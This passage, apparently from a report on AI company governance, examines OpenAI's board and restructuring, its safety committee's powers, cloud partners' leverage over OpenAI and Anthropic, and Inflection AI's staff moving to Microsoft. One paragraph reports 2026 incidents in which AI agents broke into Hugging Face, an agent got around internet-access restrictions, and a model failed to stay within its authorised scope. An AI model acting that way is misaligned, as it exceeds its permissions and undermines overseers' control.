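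Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety had been the problem, and that he had wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

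The new board also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gives staff a safer way to report concerns like those Murati and Sutskever had passed on through screenshots and a disappearing email. It may help future directors learn about problems earlier, but it does not stop employees from leaving when directors act on what they learn.

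## OpenAI's restructuring: funders' conditions and the attorneys general

OpenAI's employees overturned a board decision in five days. Its funders took about eight years to change who owns OpenAI and how much the nonprofit can still decide, mostly by attaching conditions to their money.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and Elon Musk was one of its main donors. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company with him. According to the account OpenAI published in 2024, after Musk had sued, he asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and he withheld his funding during the talks. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. The other founders refused to give one person so much control.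 Musk then suggested that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

This is OpenAI's account of a dispute that ended in court, although the company published emails from the time to support it. If it is right, Musk tried to gain control by withdrawing money, and failed because somebody else could replace it. OpenAI was then spending tens of millions of dollars a year, which a single rich supporter could provide, but its later funders were much harder to replace.

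In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors received a share of profits up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

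OpenAI's nonprofit had full control but little ordinary equity, which press reports from 2023 put at about 2%. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had a claim on roughly 49% of the profits.

### Money with a deadline

Altman's dismissal in 2023 started the effort to change OpenAI's structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn their investment into debt if the company did not become a for-profit business within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

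The Japanese technology investor SoftBank set a similar condition. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion in October 2025, first announced in March, provided that OpenAI completed its restructuring. Sherwood News gives the amount at risk as $20 billion and the deadline as the end of 2025, and adds that missing the deadline could have wrecked OpenAI's strained partnership with Microsoft.

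OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, because it could hardly issue ordinary shares while Microsoft had a claim on so much of its profits. Microsoft had still not agreed in May 2025. The two companies reached a provisional agreement in September and signed a final one in October. Microsoft (2025) then announced that it "supports the OpenAI board moving forward" with the restructuring. The decision was legally the board's, as this statement implies, but for months the board could not act without Microsoft's support.

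None of these funders could order the conversion, because the nonprofit's directors had to approve it. On Engadget's and SiliconANGLE's figures, a refusal would have turned $6.6 billion into debt and put another $22.5 billion at risk, about $29 billion in all. That was nearly six times OpenAI's 2024 loss of around $5 billion. In 2026 The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, $29 billion would last less than eight months.

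A refusal would not have ruined OpenAI immediately. A company doesn't usually have to repay a debt on the day it arises, so the directors could have spent some months looking for other investors, which their predecessors had no time to do in November 2023. But new investors would probably have wanted ordinary shares too.

Withholding money could also have hurt the funders. Investors rarely gain by underfunding a company they already partly own, and Microsoft had built products on OpenAI's models. The funders' conditions gave the directors a strong reason to restructure, but the two sides could still bargain over what the new structure would be.

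The directors had much more freedom before OpenAI took the $6.6 billion than after. They voted on the final plan in October 2025, but OpenAI had accepted the debt condition a year earlier, before publishing even a first plan. A board that wants a real choice about its company's structure therefore needs to examine the terms of each funding round closely, because by the time of the formal vote, refusing may harm the company more than the directors can accept.

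### Why the first plan failed

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that ran the whole business, while the nonprofit kept shares and pursued charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that, given the amount of capital it was raising, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

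The attorneys general of Delaware and California could both challenge this. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits registered elsewhere. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the conversion came out, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. Rob Bonta of California also investigated.

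In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Bret Taylor, the chair, attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Former employees, labour groups, nonprofits and Musk had objected publicly too, which may have made the officials more determined, but only the attorneys general could take OpenAI to court on behalf of the public.

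Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the attorneys general did not need the company's staff, Microsoft's computers or anybody's investment to do their work, so nobody could defeat them by withdrawing them. The funders' deadline probably helped the attorneys general too, because a lawsuit that ran past the end of 2025 might have cost OpenAI SoftBank's money even if OpenAI had eventually won.

The attorneys general were under some pressure, however, because a company that can move its offices has bargaining power even with a regulator. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion in economic benefit to the state. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California and must give notice before moving.

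The funders accepted the revised plan even though the nonprofit kept the right to choose the directors. They received ordinary shares without a profit cap, which OpenAI had said they needed. This suggests that under the first plan the nonprofit would have given up more control than was necessary to raise the money. The investors may have preferred a company without a nonprofit above it, but not strongly enough to withdraw.

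### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26% of the shares (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In January 2025, press reports had put the nonprofit's likely stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

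The Foundation controls the PBC through a separate class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and the board can remove them at any time. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most new classes of shares that can vote on directors. Issuing ordinary shares to new investors therefore doesn't dilute these rights.

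The other shareholders did get the power to remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group, which includes a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, had campaigned against the first plan. If votes followed the stakes at closing, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would have required the support of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which was impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation could then have appointed the replacement, so the other shareholders could use this power to pressure directors but not to choose them.

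Funding rounds have since reduced the Foundation's percentage. OpenAI (2026) reported on 31 March that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The existing shares were thus worth $730 billion. If the Foundation bought nothing in that round, its stake fell to

26% × 730 / 852 ≈ 22%

and Microsoft's, on the same assumption, to about 23%. These are estimates, and they assume that OpenAI issued no other new shares and that investors pay everything they committed. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of this depends on preset conditions, according to The Japan News' *OpenAI Gets $110 Billion in Funding from a Trio of Tech Powerhouses* (2026). Without that $35 billion, the Foundation would hold about 23%.

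The Foundation became much richer because OpenAI's value rose by more than enough to offset the Foundation's smaller share. Its 26% stake is worth about $190 billion at the $730 billion valuation. Its tax filing listed $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites The New York Times. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of that year.

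This wealth makes safety decisions harder for the Foundation. The old nonprofit's finances depended little on any particular model release. Almost all of the Foundation's assets are now OpenAI shares, so a safety decision that lowers the share price reduces what it can spend on disease research or anything else. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed. The Foundation can say that its mission comes first, but its directors will have to act on that even when a delay costs the charity several billion dollars.

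### Special rules for safety

The most unusual concession the attorneys general obtained was that OpenAI's PBC directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, without the usual balancing against stockholders' interests. If investors complain about revenue lost by delaying a dangerous model, the directors can point to the charter, which forbids them to consider that loss.

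The rule does not extend to OpenAI's other decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the omission of lobbying, for example, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission. People will sometimes disagree about whether a decision concerns safety. A board that shortens a model's testing to meet a launch date could call this a scheduling decision, although it seems clear that the rule should apply.

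The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures and halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum with California requires the PBC and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The SSC already had its powers under a board resolution from September 2024, but OpenAI must now tell the attorney general before changing them materially.

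Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. He cannot serve as a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety. This makes the committee less dependent on executives choosing to tell it about problems, although the PBC's directors may not know about them either.

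The attorneys general can enforce all this. Senior people at the PBC must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The attorney general has no veto and would have to go to court to stop either step. Still, this oversight is much stronger than at a typical PBC, where only stockholders can sue over the balance between profit and mission.

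### Seven directors on both boards

The overlap between the two boards makes the Foundation's control look weaker. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation had the right to dismiss the PBC's directors, but almost all of them were also Foundation directors.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The argument has some merit, because the directors of 2023 knew too little about the business, and directors who also run it will know more. But they will also have approved the plans they may later need to stop, and they owe duties to both organisations. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), prefers the outcome to earlier proposals but says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's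 hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The directors did try to assert their authority in 2023, but they failed, so the attempt does little to refute him.

Public officials defended the Foundation's rights for the sake of the mission, but those rights may also protect OpenAI's leaders from its investors. Not For Private Gain points out that if most directors are loyal to the PBC, the right to choose the board mainly strengthens those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

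In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board and became a non-voting observer at the PBC. Delaware had required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the PBC's board within a year, and his appointment met that requirement. He and Kolter are still a small minority of the Foundation's board.

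### Who stops a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, leaves the first decision on release with management. A Safety Advisory Group inside the company assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker describes. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule a decision to release, but only if it knows enough to object.

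Not For Private Gain says it is unrealistic to expect part-time directors to check a company with thousands of employees, and asked OpenAI to give Kolter's committee full-time staff and outside experts. In late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed severe risks, and divided its duties among other teams, according to Politis' *Αναταράξεις στην OpenAI ενόψει της ιστορικής εισόδου στο χρηματιστήριο*, a Cypriot report based on the Financial Times. Spreading the work may put it closer to people who know biology or cybersecurity, but it could also leave the committee without one group to ask about a model as a whole.

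OpenAI halted some training and a model release in 2026. In July, AI agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and much of the use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

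These decisions delayed valuable products, so they count against the view that OpenAI never lets safety interfere with business. They are much weaker evidence about the SSC, because the reports attribute them to OpenAI, and an order in the company's name could have come from Altman, another executive or the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his designate decided first whether to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and if they didn't want to release it, the committee had nothing to overrule. It is also unclear whether the SSC could have ordered the training pauses. It has an explicit power to halt releases, but whether it can halt training depends on how broadly one reads its right to require "mitigation measures".

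Only a record of the SSC's own orders would show that it had used its power. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, but the memorandum does not oblige the SSC to publish its decisions. The committee could have stopped a model without being publicly credited, or approved every model it saw. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision, which would at least let the officials find out who had given an order.

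Even a documented order from the committee would be weak evidence of its power if the executives agreed with it. That power would be clear only if the committee forbade a release that Altman wanted and investors were counting on, and the release then did not happen. Its legal right to do this is much better defined than the one the directors relied on in 2023. But staff who disagreed could still leave, and funders could still refuse to invest again.

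### Investors before a stock-market listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to Dnews' *OpenAI* (2026). In September its chief executive, Altman, told Fortune that the listing would not happen that year because the industry had to deal with safety first. OpenAI had also just suffered a serious incident, so 2026 may have been a poor time to sell shares anyway. A listing in 2027 now seems more likely.

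The Financial Times reported in August that frequent changes in OpenAI's leadership had worried some investors, while others thought such changes were normal before a listing. Brad Lightcap, the longtime chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who had joined only in December, had both left. Politis's account of the report mentions doubts about the company's stability under Altman but no organised attempt to remove him.

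Investors who wanted a new chief executive would still have to persuade the board. They could threaten its members with removal, but removing them would be slow and would need the support of Microsoft or the Foundation. Investors would have more influence when OpenAI next needed money. The Information's sources expect the company to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion.

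A listing would make OpenAI less dependent on a few large funders but bring in shareholders who watch the price every day. It would also let anyone with $2 million in shares sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, although the special rule should protect decisions on safety. Employees would be able to sell their shares more easily. Some told the Financial Times that they were tired of reorganisations and saw a future share sale as a chance to leave.

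Altman has said that OpenAI's mission will come before its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He owns no equity in the company, so he would lose less from a drop than his employees or the Foundation would.

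## Cloud companies as suppliers and investors: influence without a board seat

In November 2023 Microsoft helped overturn a decision by OpenAI's board, although it had no vote on the board. Its influence came from contracts that made it OpenAI's supplier, investor and licensee. Amazon and Google have similar contracts with Anthropic and hold only non-voting shares in the company. These contracts cover where a developer may buy computing capacity, how much it must buy, who may use its technology and what information the cloud company receives. Nearly all of these terms give the cloud company some way to respond when it dislikes a decision by the developer's board.

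### What the contracts contain

Much of what the public knows about these terms comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over their agreements, documents explaining why they made them, and information about governance and competition. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by FTC staff, draws on what the companies had sent by September 2024 and on public sources. The staff anonymised or redacted confidential material, so readers can often tell that one of the three partnerships contains a term, but not which one. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

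Exclusivity probably gives a partner the most power. Until 2025, OpenAI had to run all its work on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In a dispute, an exclusive supplier can delay the developer's next model without switching anything off, by delivering new capacity slowly and refusing to let the developer buy elsewhere. But the supplier must still deliver what it has promised, and harming the developer could hurt the supplier's own products if they run on the developer's models. A *right of first refusal* gives the partner less power, because the developer must offer it each new order first but can go elsewhere if it declines. The partner can still take business that the developer wanted to give to a rival, or accept an order and deliver late.

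Some contracts also restrict how a developer releases its models. FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. A board bound by such a term could still withhold a model from everyone, but it would have more trouble limiting a release, for example by offering a risky model only through the company's own service, where staff can monitor its use. The partner could insist on equal access, although it might not want to be seen selling a model that the developer's board considered dangerous.

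In all three partnerships, the cloud company invested in the AI company, which promised to buy its cloud services. By January 2025 Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to press reports, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending", because the investor's money comes back as revenue. In a more lopsided deal in November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to the Croatian report *Novi moćan AI savez* from tportal.

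In a dispute, the cloud company can demand payment for capacity the developer no longer wants and refuse to invest again. It has some reason to be careful, because a bankrupt developer could not pay. But one cloud company in the FTC study thought its risk was small. It wrote internally that if its developer partner ran out of money, it could recover the cost of the equipment by selling the capacity to others or using it itself.

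A technology licence lets the partner continue the developer's work without the developer. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to sell products based on them. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Nadella said in November 2023 that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". What the partner can use depends on the licence's terms, and a licence can't provide research that the developer's staff have yet to do. If the licence covers unreleased models, which is the important detail for a board that wants to stop a dangerous one, the partner may already have a copy.

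Cloud companies also learn a lot about the developer's business. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, at least one let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and one cloud company saw weekly revenue figures. Some companies placed engineers inside their partner's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A cloud company that hears about a decision early can object, lobby the executives or prepare an alternative before the directors vote, although the directors don't have to follow its advice.

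A board observer attends meetings without a vote, and so can hear the directors' reasons and argue with them but cannot block anything. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the OpenAI nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its partners instead, which limited how much information Microsoft lost. Microsoft also had an earlier personal link to the board through Reid Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

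### How OpenAI came to depend less on Microsoft

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 because of Microsoft's role in Altman's return. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) contains a detailed history of the contract, though many passages were removed at the companies' request.

Microsoft had less formal authority over OpenAI in November 2023 than in 2019, but considerably more real power. When it invested $1 billion in July 2019, it became solely responsible for turning the partnership's new technology into products. It could also appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, though it never did. A second agreement, in March 2021, brought more money and gave OpenAI some right to commercialise the technology itself. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion under a contract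 that runs until 2030 and no longer included the right to appoint a director.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came largely from computing. Under the 2023 contract, Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers, OpenAI had to buy them, and OpenAI could host its models and services only on Azure. By 2024 the planned capacity was not enough, and the two companies had to negotiate additional agreements. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", as the FTC staff noted. An exclusive contract is awkward for both sides when the supplier can't meet demand, which may be why Microsoft was willing to loosen it.

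In January 2025 Microsoft gave up most of its cloud exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could now obtain capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, but Microsoft remained the only supplier for its application programming interface (API), through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. The change allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm MGX, which planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. OpenAI had also reduced its financial dependence on Microsoft through its October 2024 funding round and a $4.4 billion credit line from a group of banks.

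Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing in October 2025, as part of the agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure. In return, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI can now choose other suppliers, but it has also committed to spend far more with Microsoft than before. A board that wanted to slow the company down in 2026 would have had less reason to fear that Microsoft would withhold chips, and more reason to worry about paying for chips the company wasn't using.

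### Influence and control in UK law

The CMA can review a deal when one company gains control of another or moves to a higher level of control. UK law recognises three levels. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of votes. The next is *de facto control*, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to affect that policy significantly but not determine it. "Policy" here means the company's strategy and its behaviour in the market. The CMA looks at supply contracts and financial dependence as well as votes and board seats, and acknowledges there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control.

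Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but in September 2024 it changed its position and gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its control over things OpenAI needed. OpenAI was then preparing to restructure and wanted better terms from Microsoft, so it had a reason to emphasise its dependence. But the CMA reviewed internal documents from both companies, which supported much of what OpenAI said.

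Microsoft's power over OpenAI's computing supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. However, OpenAI decided for itself which models to develop, found new investors and made a deal with Apple to put ChatGPT on Apple devices. The CMA's published examples concern commercial deals, and none shows Microsoft using its computing capacity to overturn a decision about safety.

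The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. It could not take the case further because Microsoft had already had material influence in 2019, and the time limit for reviewing that had passed. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. Critics suspected political pressure. According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, the formal inquiry had opened only a day before the decision, after more than a year of preliminary work, and the campaign group Foxglove said big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

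The CMA asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in early 2025, and gave particular weight to OpenAI's new freedom to buy capacity elsewhere. OpenAI did not have that freedom when its directors dismissed Altman, which affects what we can infer about boards from the decision. The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events around the dismissal. It thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that he, OpenAI's executives and its staff had also played important parts.

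A partner that falls well short of de facto control can still defeat a board on a single decision. It can get a dismissal reversed by putting enough pressure on the right people for a few days, whereas determining a company's policy means getting its way on most large questions for years. The CMA's test is designed to identify mergers, so it is the wrong test for a board judging its own independence.

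The CMA also examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both inquiries, according to the FTC staff report. The CMA can review a deal only if it gives one company more control over the other and meets a threshold for either UK turnover or combined market share, which must be above 25%. A closed inquiry therefore doesn't prove that a cloud company lacks influence.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

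Much more detail about Anthropic's contracts became public as it prepared to list its shares. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September 2026 and reported the purchase commitments in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (CNA). *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times) reported that two of the three figures were higher in the public filing of 26 October. A week later, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that the Google figure had risen again in an amended version.

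| Minimum purchases from | Draft, September 2026 | Public filing, 26 October | Amended filing, early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Total | $252.5 billion | $269.4 billion | $276.2 billion |

Much larger totals, from $518 billion to $807 billion, have also circulated. They include equipment leases and contracts that Anthropic can cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the highest total as a fixed debt.

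Anthropic owes the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, and must pay Google or Amazon the difference if it spends less than it promised. It can cancel the Amazon and Microsoft contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Spread evenly over the periods in the draft, which run from about six and a half years for Microsoft to ten for Amazon, the commitments come to roughly $35 billion a year. That would be about half of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion, according to the blog thezvi. The actual payments will be less even, because Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

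If Anthropic's board stopped a model for safety reasons, the company would still have to pay for the chips, but it could use them to run its existing models for customers or to train something else. Anthropic says customers regularly want more computing capacity than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the minimum applies to the contract as a whole, Anthropic could also make up a shortfall later. A short pause might therefore cost little under these contracts.

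A long halt to all training would be harder. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing, and new customers might not use all the capacity that a halt would free. Existing customers might also move to a competitor with newer models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic is bound to its suppliers for years.

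The suppliers' financing also rewards growth. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in three instalments, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a certain amount of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A board that slowed the company down could lose some of this $45 billion even if neither supplier objected. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so its directors could afford to lose the money far more easily than OpenAI's could in 2025, at least until the larger bills arrive.

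Anthropic's contract with Musk's xAI could bring up to $84.5 billion of spending through 2029, according to the draft, but most of it can be cancelled with 90 days' notice. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment firm's account of an earlier version, says either side can give notice. Anthropic's board could therefore pause and stop paying within three months, but xAI, a competitor, could withdraw the capacity just as quickly. The long contracts with Google and Amazon make a pause more expensive but give Anthropic a firmer claim to its supply.

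### Dependence in both directions

Cloud companies also depend on AI developers, and some people conclude that neither side can really threaten the other. Amazon, for example, built its Rainier data centre campus to train and run Anthropic's models. It reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. It also earns money by selling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its own customers. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of such sales in 2025, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose these fees, the cloud revenue from Anthropic and much of the value of its shares.

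Anthropic has also taken care not to depend on a single supplier. Google accounts for 44% of Anthropic's minimum purchases from the three cloud companies, Amazon for 40% and Microsoft for 16%. Anthropic has built software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It is also starting to lease chips for data centres that other companies will run for it, partly to rely less on suppliers that compete with it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. No single cloud company could stop all of Anthropic's work the way Microsoft could in principle have stopped OpenAI's in 2023.

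A split would still hurt Anthropic much sooner than Microsoft. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft average about $7 billion a year, less than 3% of Microsoft's revenue of $245 billion in its 2024 financial year, so Microsoft could carry on without them. Anthropic already has less capacity than its customers want, so losing even its smallest cloud supplier would hurt immediately, and replacing it could take a long time. Anthropic also made 48% of its revenue through the three clouds in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, so losing a supplier could mean losing customers as well as chips.

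The suppliers have protected themselves too. Anthropic must pay them for capacity it doesn't use, and as long as chips are scarce, they can sell released capacity to somebody else. All three also develop their own AI models, and Microsoft holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company can therefore apply pressure without ending the relationship. It could give its own models priority when it allocates chips, recommend them to customers, or turn down the next request for money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers could curtail, reprice or terminate its access to computing, and that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

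Mutual dependence makes a sudden cut-off unlikely, because it would be so expensive for the supplier. But a dependent supplier can cause more trouble than an indifferent one for a board that wants to put safety ahead of growth. A cloud company that has built data centres for one developer, sells its models and owns a large stake in it will lose money if the developer withdraws a profitable model. Microsoft intervened at OpenAI in 2023 for a similar reason.

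## Three start-ups that lost people or money: Inflection AI, Stability AI and Thinking Machines Lab

Cloud companies gained influence over AI developers through contracts that run for years, but a company that only wants a developer's researchers can offer them jobs without a vote. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 but never had to honour the offer, because Altman returned. Four months later, Microsoft hired almost everyone at another start-up, Inflection AI.

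In the same week of March 2024, Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI, although he said he held a majority of the votes. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab lost its chief technology officer and two other researchers to OpenAI, even though its chief executive reportedly had a deciding vote on the board. These cases matter here because Inflection lost its staff, Stability AI ran short of money, and Thinking Machines lost a few leading people while it still had plenty of money. None of the disputes was about model safety.

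### Inflection AI: a whole team moves to Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be supportive as well as clever. In 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Microsoft had invested in it and given it a line of credit.

Inflection's directors and shareholders had authority over the company's models, brand, cash and right to sue anyone who misused its secrets, but they could not stop its roughly 70 employees from resigning.

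On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues, but it had hired almost the entire team, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI, a new unit for consumer products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Inflection cooperated with the move. The two companies had a letter of intent by 1 March, and both made commitments intended to keep the team together.

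Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million. Of this, $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The licence was not exclusive, so Inflection could sell the same technology to others. Microsoft took no shares in Inflection, Fortune (2024) reported, citing Forbes.

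The licence fee looks high for what Microsoft got. om.co (2024) called the total unusually large for a model with so few users. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users, and that it took the licence so that its new employees could use their knowledge without risking a lawsuit. If that is right, Microsoft probably paid much of the $620 million to avoid a legal dispute with Inflection over the staff it hired.

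Inflection's investors got their money back with a small profit. Those in an early round of $225 million were to receive 1.5 times their investment, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times, according to figures from The Information in Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*. Paying both rounds in full at those rates would cost

1.5 × $225 million + 1.1 × $1,300 million ≈ $1.77 billion

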